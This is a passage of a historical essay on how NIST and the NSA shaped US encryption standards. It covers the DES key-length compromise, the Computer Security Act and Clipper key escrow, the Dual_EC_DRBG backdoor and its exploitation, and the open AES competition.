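Johnson's history also shows that the summary left out much about the key. The NSA had argued internally over whether to help at all. Its codebreakers worried that foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists would adopt a good public cipher. But the agency had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was intercepting US government and defence company telephone calls on a large scale, which made protecting American communications seem more urgent. It decided to help and then looked for ways to limit the damage to its codebreaking.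 Johnson describes officials asking whether a standard could resist everything except massive brute force but still be weak enough for a very expensive attack to break. The NSA tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56.

Diffie and Hellman's hypothetical machine would have searched every 48-bit key in less than five minutes. The 1976 workshop had rejected keys of that length for most uses, apparently without knowing that the NSA had asked for a 48-bit key. The NSA blacked out the passage about 48 bits in an earlier release of Johnson's history, leaving only the statement that the two sides had compromised on 56 bits.

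Kostyuk and Landau go further than Johnson, writing that NSA pressure forced the shorter key on IBM. The Senate committee reported that IBM agreed 56 bits were more than adequate for commercial use. Both may be true, since IBM needed export approval and so had good reason to agree. A former NSA evaluator named George gives a more flattering account of the agency in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011). He says the agency wanted the algorithm to be as strong as possible because the US government and American banks would use it. His account fits what is known about the S-boxes much better than it fits the shorter key.

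### The cost of borrowed expertise

The NSA's two jobs both favored strong S-boxes, but they conflicted over the length of the key. A weakness in the S-boxes might have helped any foreign codebreaker who discovered it, whereas a short key mainly helped whoever could afford an enormous computer, and in the 1970s that meant the NSA before almost anyone else. An adviser from outside the NSA might have pointed this out to the Bureau, but the Bureau had no one else to ask. According to the Senate committee, even the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, regarded the NSA as the only part of the government with competent cryptographers.

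The Bureau's position was weaker than in 1953, when Astin's staff had measurements that the National Academy of Sciences could inspect. With DES, the Bureau could publish every step of the algorithm but could not explain the choices behind it, so it was asking people to trust the NSA, often through Bureau staff who had worked there. Critics took the secrecy as a sign of a trap door, when it was hiding a strength. The NSA had a real reason for secrecy, since the attack was powerful and other countries apparently did not know about it. But the Bureau suffered much of the damage, and the NSA got almost no credit for its good advice on the tables until the 1990s. The secrecy also protected the bargain over the key, which was less defensible.

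Once DES was in use, it was hard to correct. The Bureau had promised to review the standard every five years, and it did so in 1983 and 1988. By 1988 it had validated 31 versions of DES in chips and other hardware, and one bank payment network was using the cipher to protect messages worth $1.5 trillion a week. George says the NSA's evaluators never expected DES to last so long, so nobody provided for lengthening the key. Encrypting everything three times with different keys was a partial remedy. NIST acknowledges in its history that the Bureau knew of this in the 1970s but did not stress it in its public response. In a foreword about the machine that had just broken DES, Diffie (1998) predicted that people would keep using the cipher because they had invested so much in the equipment.

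Publishing the algorithm eventually reduced the Bureau's dependence on the NSA. Academics had done very little work on ciphers before DES, and now they had a serious one to attack. NIST's history credits DES with training a generation of codebreakers outside government, and when NIST began looking for a replacement in 1997, it could ask them to judge the candidates.

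## The Computer Security Act and the Clipper chip

In 1987 Congress passed the Computer Security Act, which put the Bureau in charge of security standards for civilian government computers and made the NSA its adviser. The Bureau still depended on the NSA for expertise, as it had with DES. About fourteen months after the President signed the law, the two agencies agreed to give much of the authority back to the NSA. In 1994 NIST issued two standards that the NSA had designed. One of them, for the Clipper chip, gave the government a way to decrypt what the chip's users encrypted.

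### What Congress gave the Bureau

Congress passed the law in reaction to a directive that President Reagan signed in 1984. The directive allowed the NSA's director to review and approve all security standards for information systems, including the Bureau's, according to *Communications Privacy* (1993), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO). An NSA official later wrote in a memo that the agency had "engineered" the directive. EPIC, a privacy group, obtained the memo through a records request and quotes it on its web page *Computer Security Act of 1987*.

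In 1985 the NSA announced that after 1987 it would stop endorsing new products that used DES. It wanted industry to switch to a secret cipher that it would control. A bankers' representative told Congress that DES was still considered secure, that switching would be expensive, and that banks could not use a classified American cipher abroad.

U.S. Congress' *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988) gave the Bureau the job of writing standards to protect "sensitive" information in federal computers, such as personal records covered by privacy law. These standards did not cover military or classified systems. The Bureau had to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines, but only where it judged that they suited civilian needs. The Act also created an advisory board with a chairman and twelve other members, including eight from outside the government and at least one from the NSA.

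Only the President could overrule a standard once the Secretary of Commerce had issued it, and the President could not delegate that power. The President also had to publish the decision and promptly notify two congressional committees, so that Congress would know if national security was overriding a civilian standard.

Kostyuk and Landau argue that the advisory clause itself gave the NSA significant control. That seems too strong, because the Bureau was free to reject the advice. It did so in 1988, when it renewed DES for general use after the NSA had recommended limiting it to financial transactions. The U.S. Code still requires NIST to consult the NSA, among other agencies, when it develops these standards, but does not require NIST to agree.

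### The memorandum of 1989

In March 1989, NIST's acting director Raymond Kammer and the director of the NSA signed a memorandum on how to carry out the Act. NIST promised to request the NSA's assistance on "all matters related to cryptographic algorithms", and to accept the NSA's security ratings of certain computer systems without evaluating the systems again. *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (Schneier, 1996) reprints the memorandum in full.

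The memorandum also set up a Technical Working Group with three members from each agency. Before NIST could publicly disclose a security technique it was developing for sensitive information, the group had to check that the technique was consistent with national security. NIST could not act while a disagreement was unresolved. If the agencies could not settle it within 60 days, either could take it to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and it might then go to the President.

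GAO objected to the memorandum within weeks. In *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, Socolar (1989) told a House subcommittee that NIST appeared to have granted the NSA more than the consultative role the Act gave it. The President could now block a standard before its publication, without the notice to Congress that the Act required. NIST replied that the review covered only proposed research projects. Socolar answered that the NSA could still delay work NIST thought worthwhile. He conceded that the memorandum did not legally bind the Secretary of Commerce, who might still exercise strong control.

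The NSA had a reasonable argument for early review. If it waited for NIST to announce a draft standard before objecting, the technique would already be public and could not be made secret again. NSA officials made this point to the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research office of Congress, for its 1994 report, *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments*. The argument justifies consulting the NSA early, but not letting it hold up a project indefinitely. Officials of both agencies also told OTA that nobody had ever used the Act's appeal process. They took this as a sign that the relationship worked well, but it could equally mean that NIST gave way before there was anything to appeal.

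A 1989 case suggests that NIST did give way to the NSA. NIST wanted a standard for generating DES keys that an attacker could not predict, and it asked the NSA for help. The NSA disapproved and refused to help, so NIST dropped the project. According to a NIST memorandum that GAO reviewed, the NSA's main worry was that the standard would help private companies achieve better security.

### Few staff and borrowed money

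NIST had little capacity to act independently. According to OTA, its computer security programme had an appropriation of $1.0 million and the equivalent of 17 full-time staff in fiscal year 1988. The appropriation rose to $2.7 million the next year and $4.4 million by 1994, when NIST expected to have 38 staff. They had to cover everything from passwords to training, as well as encryption. NIST also received about $2 million in 1994 from other agencies, mainly the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA.

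The NSA's budget was largely secret, so it can't be compared precisely with NIST's, but there was no real dispute that the NSA had the experts. A NIST representative told GAO that NIST could not develop and evaluate encryption algorithms without assistance. NIST's deputy director told Congress in 1994 that it made economic sense to use the NSA's skills. He was probably right, but saving money this way left NIST unable to check the NSA's advice. The problem continued after the 1990s. FCW's *Budget puts squeeze on computer security research* (2004) reported that a lack of money had forced NIST to hand the NSA a product-certification programme that the two had run jointly.

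### A standard for signatures but not for secrets

The working group's first big test was a standard for digital signatures. These rely on public-key cryptography, in which each person has a private key and a matching public one. The sender signs a message with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check who signed the message and whether anyone has altered it since.

Some public-key methods also let two people who have never met exchange a secret key over an open line and then use it to encrypt their messages. The NSA liked this use much less. RSA, the most widely accepted method, could do both, and IBM, Apple, Lotus and Microsoft had already licensed it.

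NIST started looking for a public-key standard in 1982 but stopped at the NSA's request. When it tried again in 1989, its representatives in the working group preferred RSA. Seven months later, the NSA briefed them on a set of candidates that did not include RSA. The NSA developed an algorithm that could sign messages but not encrypt them, and NIST proposed it as the Digital Signature Standard in August 1991.

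Outsiders learned about the NSA's part largely from records, including minutes of the working group's meetings, that the advocacy group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. An NSA official complained to OTA that these records gave a false picture, because NIST's management and the NSA had agreed on the signature standard. The official may have been partly right, since Kostyuk and Landau report that Kammer deferred to the NSA's members and overrode NIST's own. If so, the NSA did not need to use its power to appeal, because it had persuaded Kammer, who was in charge of the NIST members who disagreed.

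NIST also had its own legitimate reason to avoid RSA. The algorithm was patented, and NIST wanted a standard that anyone could use without paying royalties. But this does not explain why NIST proposed no key-exchange standard at all, which GAO attributed to the concerns of the NSA and the FBI.

Most private comments on the proposal were negative. Companies expected to have to build one version of their products for the government and another, using RSA, for everyone else. RSA was also faster at checking signatures, which matters because a bank may check the signature on a payment many times. In December 1991 the advisory board that Congress had created voted to tell NIST's director that the standard had grave problems. NIST raised the maximum length of the number on which the algorithm's strength depends from 512 to 1,024 bits, but did not add key exchange. The Commerce Department issued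 the standard in May 1994, and NIST added RSA signatures to it in 1998.

The signature algorithm showed no sign of a backdoor. The NSA's influence appeared mainly in what NIST left out, which is harder for an outside reviewer to detect than a flaw in the mathematics.

### How Clipper worked

The NSA offered NIST the technique behind Clipper in 1990, but NIST turned it down because the cipher was secret and could not run in software. In April 1993 President Clinton directed the Commerce Department to write a standard for the technique anyway. This time the pressure came from the president rather than through the working group.

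Clipper was a chip for encrypting telephone calls. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a new 80-bit session key, which the chips used to scramble the conversation with Skipjack, a classified cipher designed by the NSA. Since the key was 24 bits longer than DES's, trying every key would take about 17 million times as many attempts.

Each chip also had its own serial number and permanent key. Before the conversation began, the chip sent a block of data called the law enforcement access field. It contained the serial number, a copy of the session key encrypted with the chip's permanent key, and a 16-bit number, called a checksum, for detecting errors or tampering. The chip encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that all Clipper chips shared. The receiving chip checked the field and refused to decrypt the call if the checksum was wrong.

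The government split every chip's permanent key into two parts. NIST held one part and an office of the Treasury held the other, an arrangement called key escrow. Police with legal authority for a wiretap would decrypt the field with the family key to read the chip's serial number. They would then request both parts of that chip's permanent key and combine them to recover the session key. Neither agency could recover the session key with its part alone.

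### The case for escrow

The government had a real problem, because a court can authorise a wiretap but the recording is useless if nobody can decrypt it. The FBI was already worried that digital telephone networks would make wiretaps harder, and a good federal encryption standard would probably spread to criminals' telephones along with everyone else's. Escrow could give the public strong encryption without ending lawful surveillance, and it was in some ways better for users than a deliberately short key like that of DES. The NSA pointed out to Congress that other countries were restricting encryption through licences, whereas private use of Clipper was voluntary.

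That last feature was also the plan's main weakness. A criminal who expected a wiretap could buy a different encryption product. By April 1994 the Software Publishers Association had counted 763 of them, from 366 companies in at least 33 countries. Clipper might still have caught careless criminals, who are fairly common, but it would have exposed honest users to a new risk because the executive branch held both halves of every key. According to press reports that OTA cites, even Vice President Gore regarded this arrangement as an interim solution.

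NIST planned elaborate precautions, such as requiring two people to be present whenever anyone handled a stored key part. It estimated that the two escrow offices would cost $16 million a year to run, more than three times its own appropriation for computer security. But users could not inspect Skipjack, and Diffie told Congress that a Commerce Department standard seemed to be "under the effective control of a Department of Defense agency".

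### 320 comments and an unwanted chip

The NSA had been developing the system for more than three years before the government requested public comments in June 1993. NIST received 320 comments, only two of them supportive, and adopted the standard anyway in February 1994. Asking for comments and then ignoring nearly all of them probably damaged NIST's reputation more than simply announcing a presidential decision would have. Few outsiders knew that NIST's staff had fought for RSA or that NIST had once rejected Clipper, because those arguments were private.

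A few months later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, showed how to defeat the escrow system. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so Blaze could generate access fields at random and test them on a chip until it accepted one. This would take about 65,000 attempts on average, which was too slow to be convenient for an ordinary telephone call. But the receiving chip could not detect that the field contained no usable copy of the session key. Two people could then talk with Skipjack's full protection, and the police could not decrypt what they said.

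The flaw Blaze found was in the part of the design meant to give police access, which the NSA had strong reason to get right. He had not broken Skipjack, and his method did not expose anyone's conversations. OTA suggested that a more open inspection before adoption would have let the government deal with such problems earlier.

Private customers showed little interest in Clipper. The government had stored the keys for 17,000 chips by June 1994, and the Justice Department alone planned to spend an estimated $12.5 million. In July Gore promised to explore other forms of escrow for computer networks, including unclassified ciphers, software and private-sector key holders. Clipper remained the government's choice for telephones but never became the general standard its backers had wanted.

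The main outside assessment came from a committee of the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academy of Sciences (1996). Kenneth Dam of the University of Chicago Law School chaired the committee, whose members included a retired NSA official and people from Citicorp and the computer maker Digital Equipment. The committee accepted that encryption would hamper some investigations but concluded that wider use would do more good than harm, partly because encryption also prevents crime. It advised the government to try escrow in its own systems but not to promote it aggressively to others while it was still unproven. Most members had seen classified material, but the committee found that the country could debate encryption policy sensibly without it. In 1998 the government declassified Skipjack, as Diffie had urged four years earlier.

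## The Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor

The government had openly sought access to encrypted calls with Clipper, and customers had refused it. In June 2006 NIST published the dual elliptic curve deterministic random bit generator (Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual_EC), a random number generator that the NSA had designed and that very probably contained a secret backdoor. Critics suspected that two unexplained constants in Dual_EC hid a trap door. Critics of DES had suspected the same of its unexplained tables thirty years earlier, but they seem to have been wrong. Researchers repeatedly warned NIST about Dual_EC, but it told people to stop using the generator only after leaked NSA documents reached the newspapers in September 2013.

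### Why encryption needs random numbers

Computers make encryption keys from random bits so that nobody can guess them. They can collect some randomness from physical events, but too slowly for all the keys they need, so they use a random bit generator to stretch a small random seed into a long stream of bits. The generator's algorithm is published, so anyone who learns its internal state can compute all its later output.

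Some of a random number generator's output is public. When a browser opens a secure connection to a bank, the bank's server sends it a random number unencrypted, then uses other bits from the same generator to make the session's secret key. The public number should not help anyone find the key, but if the generator is predictable, an eavesdropper can calculate the key from that number and read the whole session, however strong the cipher is.

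### The algorithm and its hidden key

In cryptography, an elliptic curve is a set of points (x, y) that satisfy a certain equation, with all arithmetic done using remainders after division by a fixed prime number. There is a rule for adding two points to get a third, and multiplying a point by 5 means adding five copies of it. Multiplying is quick even when the multiplier is enormous, but on a large curve nobody knows a practical way to find the multiplier from the original point and the result.

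Dual_EC has two fixed public points, P and Q, and a secret state, which is a number s. At each step the generator does two things:

- It multiplies Q by s, takes the x-coordinate of the result, drops the top 16 bits and releases the rest as output.
- It multiplies P by s and takes the x-coordinate of the result as its next state.

On the smallest of the three curves that NIST specified, these numbers have 256 bits, so each step releases 240.

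Suppose an attacker knows a number d for which P = dQ. After seeing one output, the attacker tries all 2^16 (65,536) ways of filling in the missing bits. About half give the x-coordinate of a point on the curve, and for the correct one, that point is sQ. Multiplying it by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, and the x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state. The attacker doesn't need to find s and can use a little more output to check which guess was right.

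The points P and Q are always related by some multiplier d. Nobody can find d if the designer picks the points by a verifiably random procedure. But a designer who chooses d first and uses it to calculate one point from the other knows the secret, and the published points look the same either way.

A toy version is small enough to check by hand. Take the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2, with remainders after division by 17, and let Q = (5, 1). Adding Q to itself passes through 18 points and then starts again, so 20Q is the same as Q. The designer secretly chooses d = 3 and publishes P = 3Q = (10, 6). Numbers on this curve fit into five bits, and the toy generator drops the top two. A user's generator happens to be in state 13:

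| Step | Secret state | x-coordinate of state × Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 16 (binary 10000) | 0 (000) |
| 2 | 5 | 9 (binary 01001) | 1 (001) |
| 3 | 3 | 10 (binary 01010) | 2 (010) |

The designer sees the first output, 0. Depending on the missing bits, the full x-coordinate could be 0, 8, 16 or 24. The last is too large, and no point on the curve has an x-coordinate of 8, which leaves the points (0, 6) and (16, 13). (Each has a mirror image with the same x-coordinate, which leads to the same answer.) Multiplying these two points by 3 gives (6, 3) and (5, 16), so the next state is either 6 or 5. State 6 would produce the output 0 and state 5 the output 1. When the user's second output is 1, the designer knows that the state is 5 and can calculate the third output, 2, before the user's machine does.

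In the toy, anyone could find d by trying 18 values. The real curve has about 2^256 points.

### How it became a recommended generator

NIST recommended Dual_EC in Special Publication 800-90, later 800-90A, as one of four generators users could choose from. It was never a FIPS, although Kostyuk and Landau call it one. The confusion probably arises because vendors wanted their products certified under a separate standard, FIPS 140-2, and the certification rules covered these generators.

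The NSA's design reached NIST through other standards bodies. A financial-industry standards committee accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) began work on random numbers in 1998 and added Dual_EC to its draft in 2003. NIST staff worked on that draft too, and later reused much of the text. Meanwhile, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was finishing its own standard without Dual_EC, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted had approved the draft. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) recounts that the United States alone objected to the whole document. It supplied a 153-page replacement that included Dual_EC with the same P and Q, and ISO published a standard containing the generator in 2005. Few academics see drafts at either body, because ANSI membership is expensive and ISO admits only national standards organisations. Kostyuk and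 Landau argue that the NSA chose this route to avoid scrutiny.

In October 2004, John Kelsey of NIST, one of 800-90's two named authors, emailed Don Johnson to ask where Q came from. Johnson, who had presented Dual_EC at a NIST workshop that July, replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that Q could be generated another way, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. The other way would have made it much harder for anyone to know d. Kelsey later wrote that he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

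Others did understand the problem. In January 2005 Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, a Canadian company, filed for a patent that described how P and Q could hide an "escrow key" and how to choose them to prevent this. Both men took part in the ANSI committee's discussions but apparently did not report the problem there. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported it to the committee that year, according to Kelsey. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way", that devices already used them and needed certification, and that other users could reasonably generate their own.

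NIST followed that suggestion in a way that made it nearly useless. It added instructions for generating new points, but advised readers to use the NSA's, and its certification rules allowed only those. NIST told its reviewers in 2014 that it knew of no vendor that had ever asked to have different ones certified.

A second problem emerged after NIST published its draft in December 2005. Some 240-bit outputs have more valid completions than others and so appear slightly too often. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian mathematician, showed that the output was measurably biased. Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko in Eindhoven improved the attack in May and concluded that the generator was insecure. Gjøsteen conceded that the practical effect was modest, but a generator's output should be indistinguishable from random bits. The simple remedy was to drop many more bits at each step.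 Dropping half of the 256, for example, would also have left the owner of d with 2^128 completions, far too many to try.

Both papers missed the 1 February 2006 deadline for comments. NIST still acted on a comment from one company on 3 February and considered others from Johnson on 31 March. It published Dual_EC in June without correcting the bias.

In March 2007 NIST revised the algorithm in a way that repaired a fault in the backdoor, whether or not anyone at NIST realised it. The generator lets users mix in extra input, such as the time of day, when they request bits. In the 2006 version, this input often broke the link between the output an attacker saw and the generator's next state. The revision restored the link by adding one more multiplication by P at the end of each request. NIST said the change was meant to protect numbers already generated if someone stole the current state, but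 Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler and faster change would have protected them without helping an attacker.

Ferguson and his Microsoft colleague Dan Shumow made the possible backdoor public that August in a short talk at a large cryptography conference. In November, the security writer Bruce Schneier told readers of *Wired* not to use Dual_EC under any circumstances. NIST replied that it had no evidence anyone had the "secret numbers" and that it would not withdraw the algorithm. Most academic cryptographers then forgot about it, assuming nobody would use such a slow and suspect generator.

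### What the backdoor was worth

In 2004, two years before NIST published Dual_EC, RSA Security made it the default generator in BSAFE, software that other firms built into their products. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the company $10 million to do so. RSA Security denied knowingly adopting a flawed generator but did not deny the payment. Customers who kept the default were exposed even if they had never heard of Dual_EC.

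Nobody outside the NSA is known to have d for the published points, so researchers measuring the danger had to build their own backdoor. Checkoway, Fredrikson, Niederhagen and colleagues (2014), in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, replaced P and Q in four pieces of software with points for which they did know d, and then attacked secure web connections. The C version of BSAFE was the easiest target. It sent 30 consecutive bytes of output unencrypted, which left 16 bits to guess, and a cluster of 16 processors broke the connection in under three seconds. The Java version released only 28 bytes at a time, which left 32 bits to guess, and the attack took up to 64 minutes. Attacking Microsoft's software took up to three hours when the attackers could see only one connection. With about 1,000 processors, most of the attacks would have finished within a minute.

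BSAFE also contained an optional feature called Extended Random, which let a browser ask for longer random numbers. The feature was written at the NSA's request, and turning it on would have made the attack up to 65,000 times faster.

The number of people exposed is less clear. In the fourth program, OpenSSL, a bug stopped Dual_EC from running at all, so probably nobody had used it there, although the program had passed certification. NIST counted more than 50 certified products that contained the generator but cautioned that this did not mean it was widely used. There is no public record of the NSA reading a message this way.

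Someone else apparently exploited the design. Juniper Networks sells firewalls that companies and governments use to link their offices over encrypted connections. Its NetScreen firewalls used Dual_EC with a Q that Juniper said it had generated itself. They were meant to pass the output through a second generator, which would have stopped the attack, but a programming error skipped that step. In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced its Q with a different one. Whoever supplied the new Q presumably knew the matching d, and could have decrypted traffic from the affected firewalls for about three years, until Juniper announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code.

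Dual_EC_DRBG shows a weakness in the argument, sometimes made by defenders of government access, that a backdoor is acceptable if only the government can open it. Ronald Rivest of MIT, a co-inventor of the RSA algorithm, thought that the NSA had aimed for such a backdoor, since no one could use it without the agency's d. But Edward Felten of Princeton warned in 2014 that a software vendor, or a malicious insider there, could substitute other points and gain the same access. The Juniper intruder seems to have done roughly that. Since the firewalls already contained a generator with a place for a secret key, the intruder needed to change little more than a constant.

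### Why NIST let it through

Rivest and Felten were among seven outside experts who reviewed the affair in 2014. Their individual reports appear in NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). Felten concluded that NIST had "deferred extensively to NSA" on two warnings, either of which should have been enough to remove Dual_EC. When researchers found the bias, the NSA said no correction was necessary, and NIST accepted this. When others warned of a possible backdoor, NIST trusted the NSA not to have created one. Correcting the bias would also have closed the backdoor, which Felten suggested might be why the NSA had argued against the correction.

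NIST's staff told the experts that they had asked themselves whether they thought there was a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one. To answer the first question, they had to judge the honesty of colleagues at another agency without access to the classified work, but they could have answered the second from the mathematics alone. Felten listed several ways NIST could have kept the generator safely, such as choosing new points at a public ceremony or scrambling each output with a one-way function so that nobody could work back to a point on the curve.

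The NSA's main argument was that devices already used its points. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer on the panel, considered this very weak. Two machines that share a cipher can generate random numbers differently, so NIST could have recommended new points to everyone else without breaking any existing device.

NIST probably missed this partly because it had nobody on its staff who specialised in elliptic curves. In a draft for the ANSI committee, Kelsey marked a passage on such generators as "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from, among others, "the NSA guys". NIST's staff concentrated on the two generators that they had contributed and understood. The NSA doesn't appear to have needed the power to hold up NIST's work that it had under the 1989 memorandum. (The two agencies replaced the memorandum in 2010, keeping the early review but dropping the rule that NIST could not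 act during a disagreement.)

Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, gave three further reasons. The editing committee was insular and played down outside criticism. One of its members championed Dual_EC, and committees that work by compromise tend to accept what a determined member wants if it seems harmless. NIST also kept poor records, so people raised the same concerns several times and nobody was responsible for resolving them.

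This account comes largely from NIST, which carried out a technical review but no formal investigation. Preneel and Ellen Richey, a Visa executive on the panel, wrote that they had not seen the original documents. The NSA was still vetting its correspondence with NIST for release, and nobody from the NSA attended the panel's main meeting. Preneel found NIST's explanations plausible but said he could not tell whether the NSA had also put pressure on NIST's managers, or whether NIST had been complicit. Most of the other experts accepted that NIST had acted in good faith. The 2004 emails support them, because NIST asked where Q came from and would probably not have needed to ask if it had been complicit.

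### What is known about the NSA's intent

The mathematics is certain, and the NSA certainly supplied both the algorithm and the points. If Johnson's description of Q is right, somebody at the NSA also had d, at least briefly, because the "random private key" behind Q reveals it. The leaked documents described a programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence standards. According to the *New York Times*, classified memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness the Microsoft researchers found, and had privately called its campaign for international adoption "a challenge in finesse".

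Nobody has shown publicly that the NSA kept d or used it, so both claims are inferences. The *Times* did not publish the memos, and its first article did not name Dual_EC, though its description fitted nothing else.

In 2014 Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave an innocent explanation. He said the agency wanted the generator for its own use, expected nobody else to use anything so ugly and slow, and had told NIST to let other people use any parameters they liked. His account is consistent with the NSA's answer to the committee in 2005, but it does not explain why the NSA stopped Johnson from discussing a safer Q, or why it would pay RSA Security to give the generator to thousands of other people. Bernstein and colleagues knew of no public comment from the NSA on either point. In January 2015 the NSA's research director, Michael Wertheimer, called the failure to drop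 support for Dual_EC "regrettable" but did not admit to a backdoor.

Among the experts, Rivest thought a backdoor almost certain and Felten thought it highly likely, but Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear signs that either agency had deliberately undermined the algorithm. Lipner's caution is reasonable if the question is whether intent has been proved. Still, it is hard to believe that the choice of Q, the silence about it, the uncorrected bias and the payment were unrelated, as an innocent explanation requires.

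### The reforms

Within days after the story broke, NIST advised against using Dual_EC and reopened 800-90A for comment. It removed the generator from its draft in April 2014 and made the removal final in June 2015.

NIST took longer to change how it wrote standards. It published drafts of its new process, NIST IR 7977, in February 2014 and early 2015, and the final version in 2016. The first draft listed six principles: transparency, openness, technical merit, balance, integrity and continuous improvement. Richey objected that it read like a description of what NIST already did and didn't acknowledge that anything had gone wrong. She also worried that "balance" could let almost any interest count, including the US government's, and wanted NIST to make clear that security came first.

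The later changes were more concrete. Kelsey's summary from early 2015 includes these:

- NIST would name every co-author of a standard, including those from the NSA, whom it had sometimes listed only in the acknowledgements.
- It would publish the comments it received and answer each one in public.
- It would accept comments at any time, so that a late warning would have somewhere to go.
- It would keep drafts, notes and internal analyses together for each project.
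- Algorithms from the NSA would need public review and analysis before NIST considered them.

These rules would have made it harder to get Dual_EC into the standard. Readers in 2006 would have seen that the NSA had written it, and NIST would have had to respond to Gjøsteen. But requiring a response does not ensure a good one. When NIST publicly answered Schneier in 2007, it said only that it had no evidence of wrongdoing. Kelsey himself said that the changes were mostly not enough to stop another Dual_EC, and put more faith in independent expertise, a different culture at NIST and a different relationship with the NSA.

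The visiting committee similarly told NIST to hire more cryptographers, use open competitions where it could, and be able to reject the NSA's advice. Rivest suggested a team of about 40, or at least two for every standard. He also wanted NIST to ask the NSA whether it knew anything that would make any other standard unacceptable if it were public, and to replace the doubtful standards if the NSA refused to answer. Preneel wanted to end NIST's legal duty to consult the NSA, but Congress has kept it.

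### Why NIST kept its place

Kostyuk and Landau reported in 2022 that cryptographers around the world still largely trusted NIST. They attribute this to NIST's open response to the scandal and to the lack of any credible rival.

NIST was frank about its own mistakes, and Vint Cerf of Google, another of the experts, thought its staff had probably been too hard on themselves. But it was less open before it had to be. Many of the documents about the affair, including Kelsey's exchange with Johnson, became public in 2014, after requests under the Freedom of Information Act. NIST's openness after 2013 also cannot fully explain the goodwill toward it, because Felten reported in June 2014, before the new rules existed, that cryptographers believed NIST had neither wanted the trapdoor nor knowingly allowed it. That goodwill must have come from earlier work, and Kostyuk and Landau describe fifteen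 years of cooperation between NIST and academic researchers. Without it, cryptographers might have taken the same frank account as an excuse.

The lack of a rival is easier to confirm. ANSI and ISO were the obvious alternatives, and both had standardised Dual_EC themselves, with less public review than NIST. But the lack of a rival better explains why people kept using NIST's standards than why they trusted them, since a company that sells to the US government has little choice but to use them. Stronger evidence of trust is that researchers abroad, who had no obligation to NIST, kept contributing designs and time to its work, most notably to its new standards for cryptography that resists quantum computers.

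NIST's algorithms also had competitors, although NIST had no rival institution. The current protocol for secure web connections, completed in 2018, uses NIST's standards but also offers a cipher and an elliptic curve designed by Daniel Bernstein, one of NIST's sharpest critics over Dual_EC. Users who distrust one source can switch to the other.

The NSA's contributions lost more trust than NIST did. The NSA had also supplied 15 elliptic curves that NIST recommended for digital signatures, and could not fully explain how it had chosen them. Nobody had found a flaw in these curves, and Preneel reported that most experts believed they had no backdoor. Rivest still advised NIST to assume the worst and move away from them, and Felten urged it to generate a new set in public.

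## Open competitions for encryption standards

Less than five years before it published Dual_EC, NIST completed the most admired process in its history, an open competition to replace DES. Between 1997 and 2001, it invited anyone in the world to submit a cipher and to attack the ciphers others had submitted. The winner became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which now protects web traffic, wireless networks and stored files worldwide. NIST has since used the same method for hash functions and quantum-resistant cryptography. The results have mostly been good, but openness did not prevent disputes about NIST's own conduct.

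### How NIST chose AES

In 1997 NIST needed a new cipher because DES keys were too short, but it was badly placed to propose one. Clipper had set NIST against companies that wanted to sell encryption abroad, and some people thought the private sector should write its own standards. Smid (2021), who was then the official responsible for the project, writes in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* that another cipher designed and evaluated by the government would probably have struggled to win acceptance.

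NIST published draft requirements in January 1997 and asked for comments. Key length was the most sensitive requirement after twenty years of argument over DES's 56-bit key, so NIST let a public workshop discuss it. Participants wanted 128 and 256 bits, and NIST added 192. The machine that cracked DES in 1998 would need about 10^20 years to try every possible 128-bit key. The final call for submissions, in September, required a full specification, source code, an analysis of known attacks and free use worldwide.

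NIST accepted fifteen entries, ten of them from outside the United States. The teams presented their designs in California in August 1998, and people in the audience suggested attacks on the spot. By the next conference, in Rome in March 1999, researchers had claimed attacks on five of the fifteen. NIST had no money to pay for this work, but it could offer the winner honour and the attackers a good subject for a paper. Each team also had a reason to look for faults in its rivals' designs.

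In Rome, NIST asked the attendees which ciphers should go forward. Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, received 77 votes for and one against, while LOKI97, an Australian design, received one for and 86 against. NIST called the poll unofficial, but the five finalists it chose were the ciphers that had done best: Rijndael, RC6, Twofish, MARS and Serpent.

Ciphers like these repeat a scrambling step for a number of rounds. Researchers attack versions with fewer rounds, and a cipher's security margin is the gap between the full cipher and the longest version they can break. NIST judged that MARS, Serpent and Twofish had large margins and Rijndael a good one, but Rijndael ran well on everything from ordinary computers to smart cards. In April 2000 the finalists' designers each named the cipher they would favour other than their own. The designers of the other four finalists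 all picked Rijndael, provided that it had at least 18 rounds instead of its 10 to 14, but NIST did not change the number of rounds.

NIST announced Rijndael's victory in October 2000 and later set out its reasons in the 67-page *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*. Some Europeans had expected NIST to favor MARS because its designer, IBM, had worked with the agency on DES. The choice of a Belgian cipher was convincing evidence against such favoritism. AES became a FIPS in December 2001.

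### What the NSA could still influence

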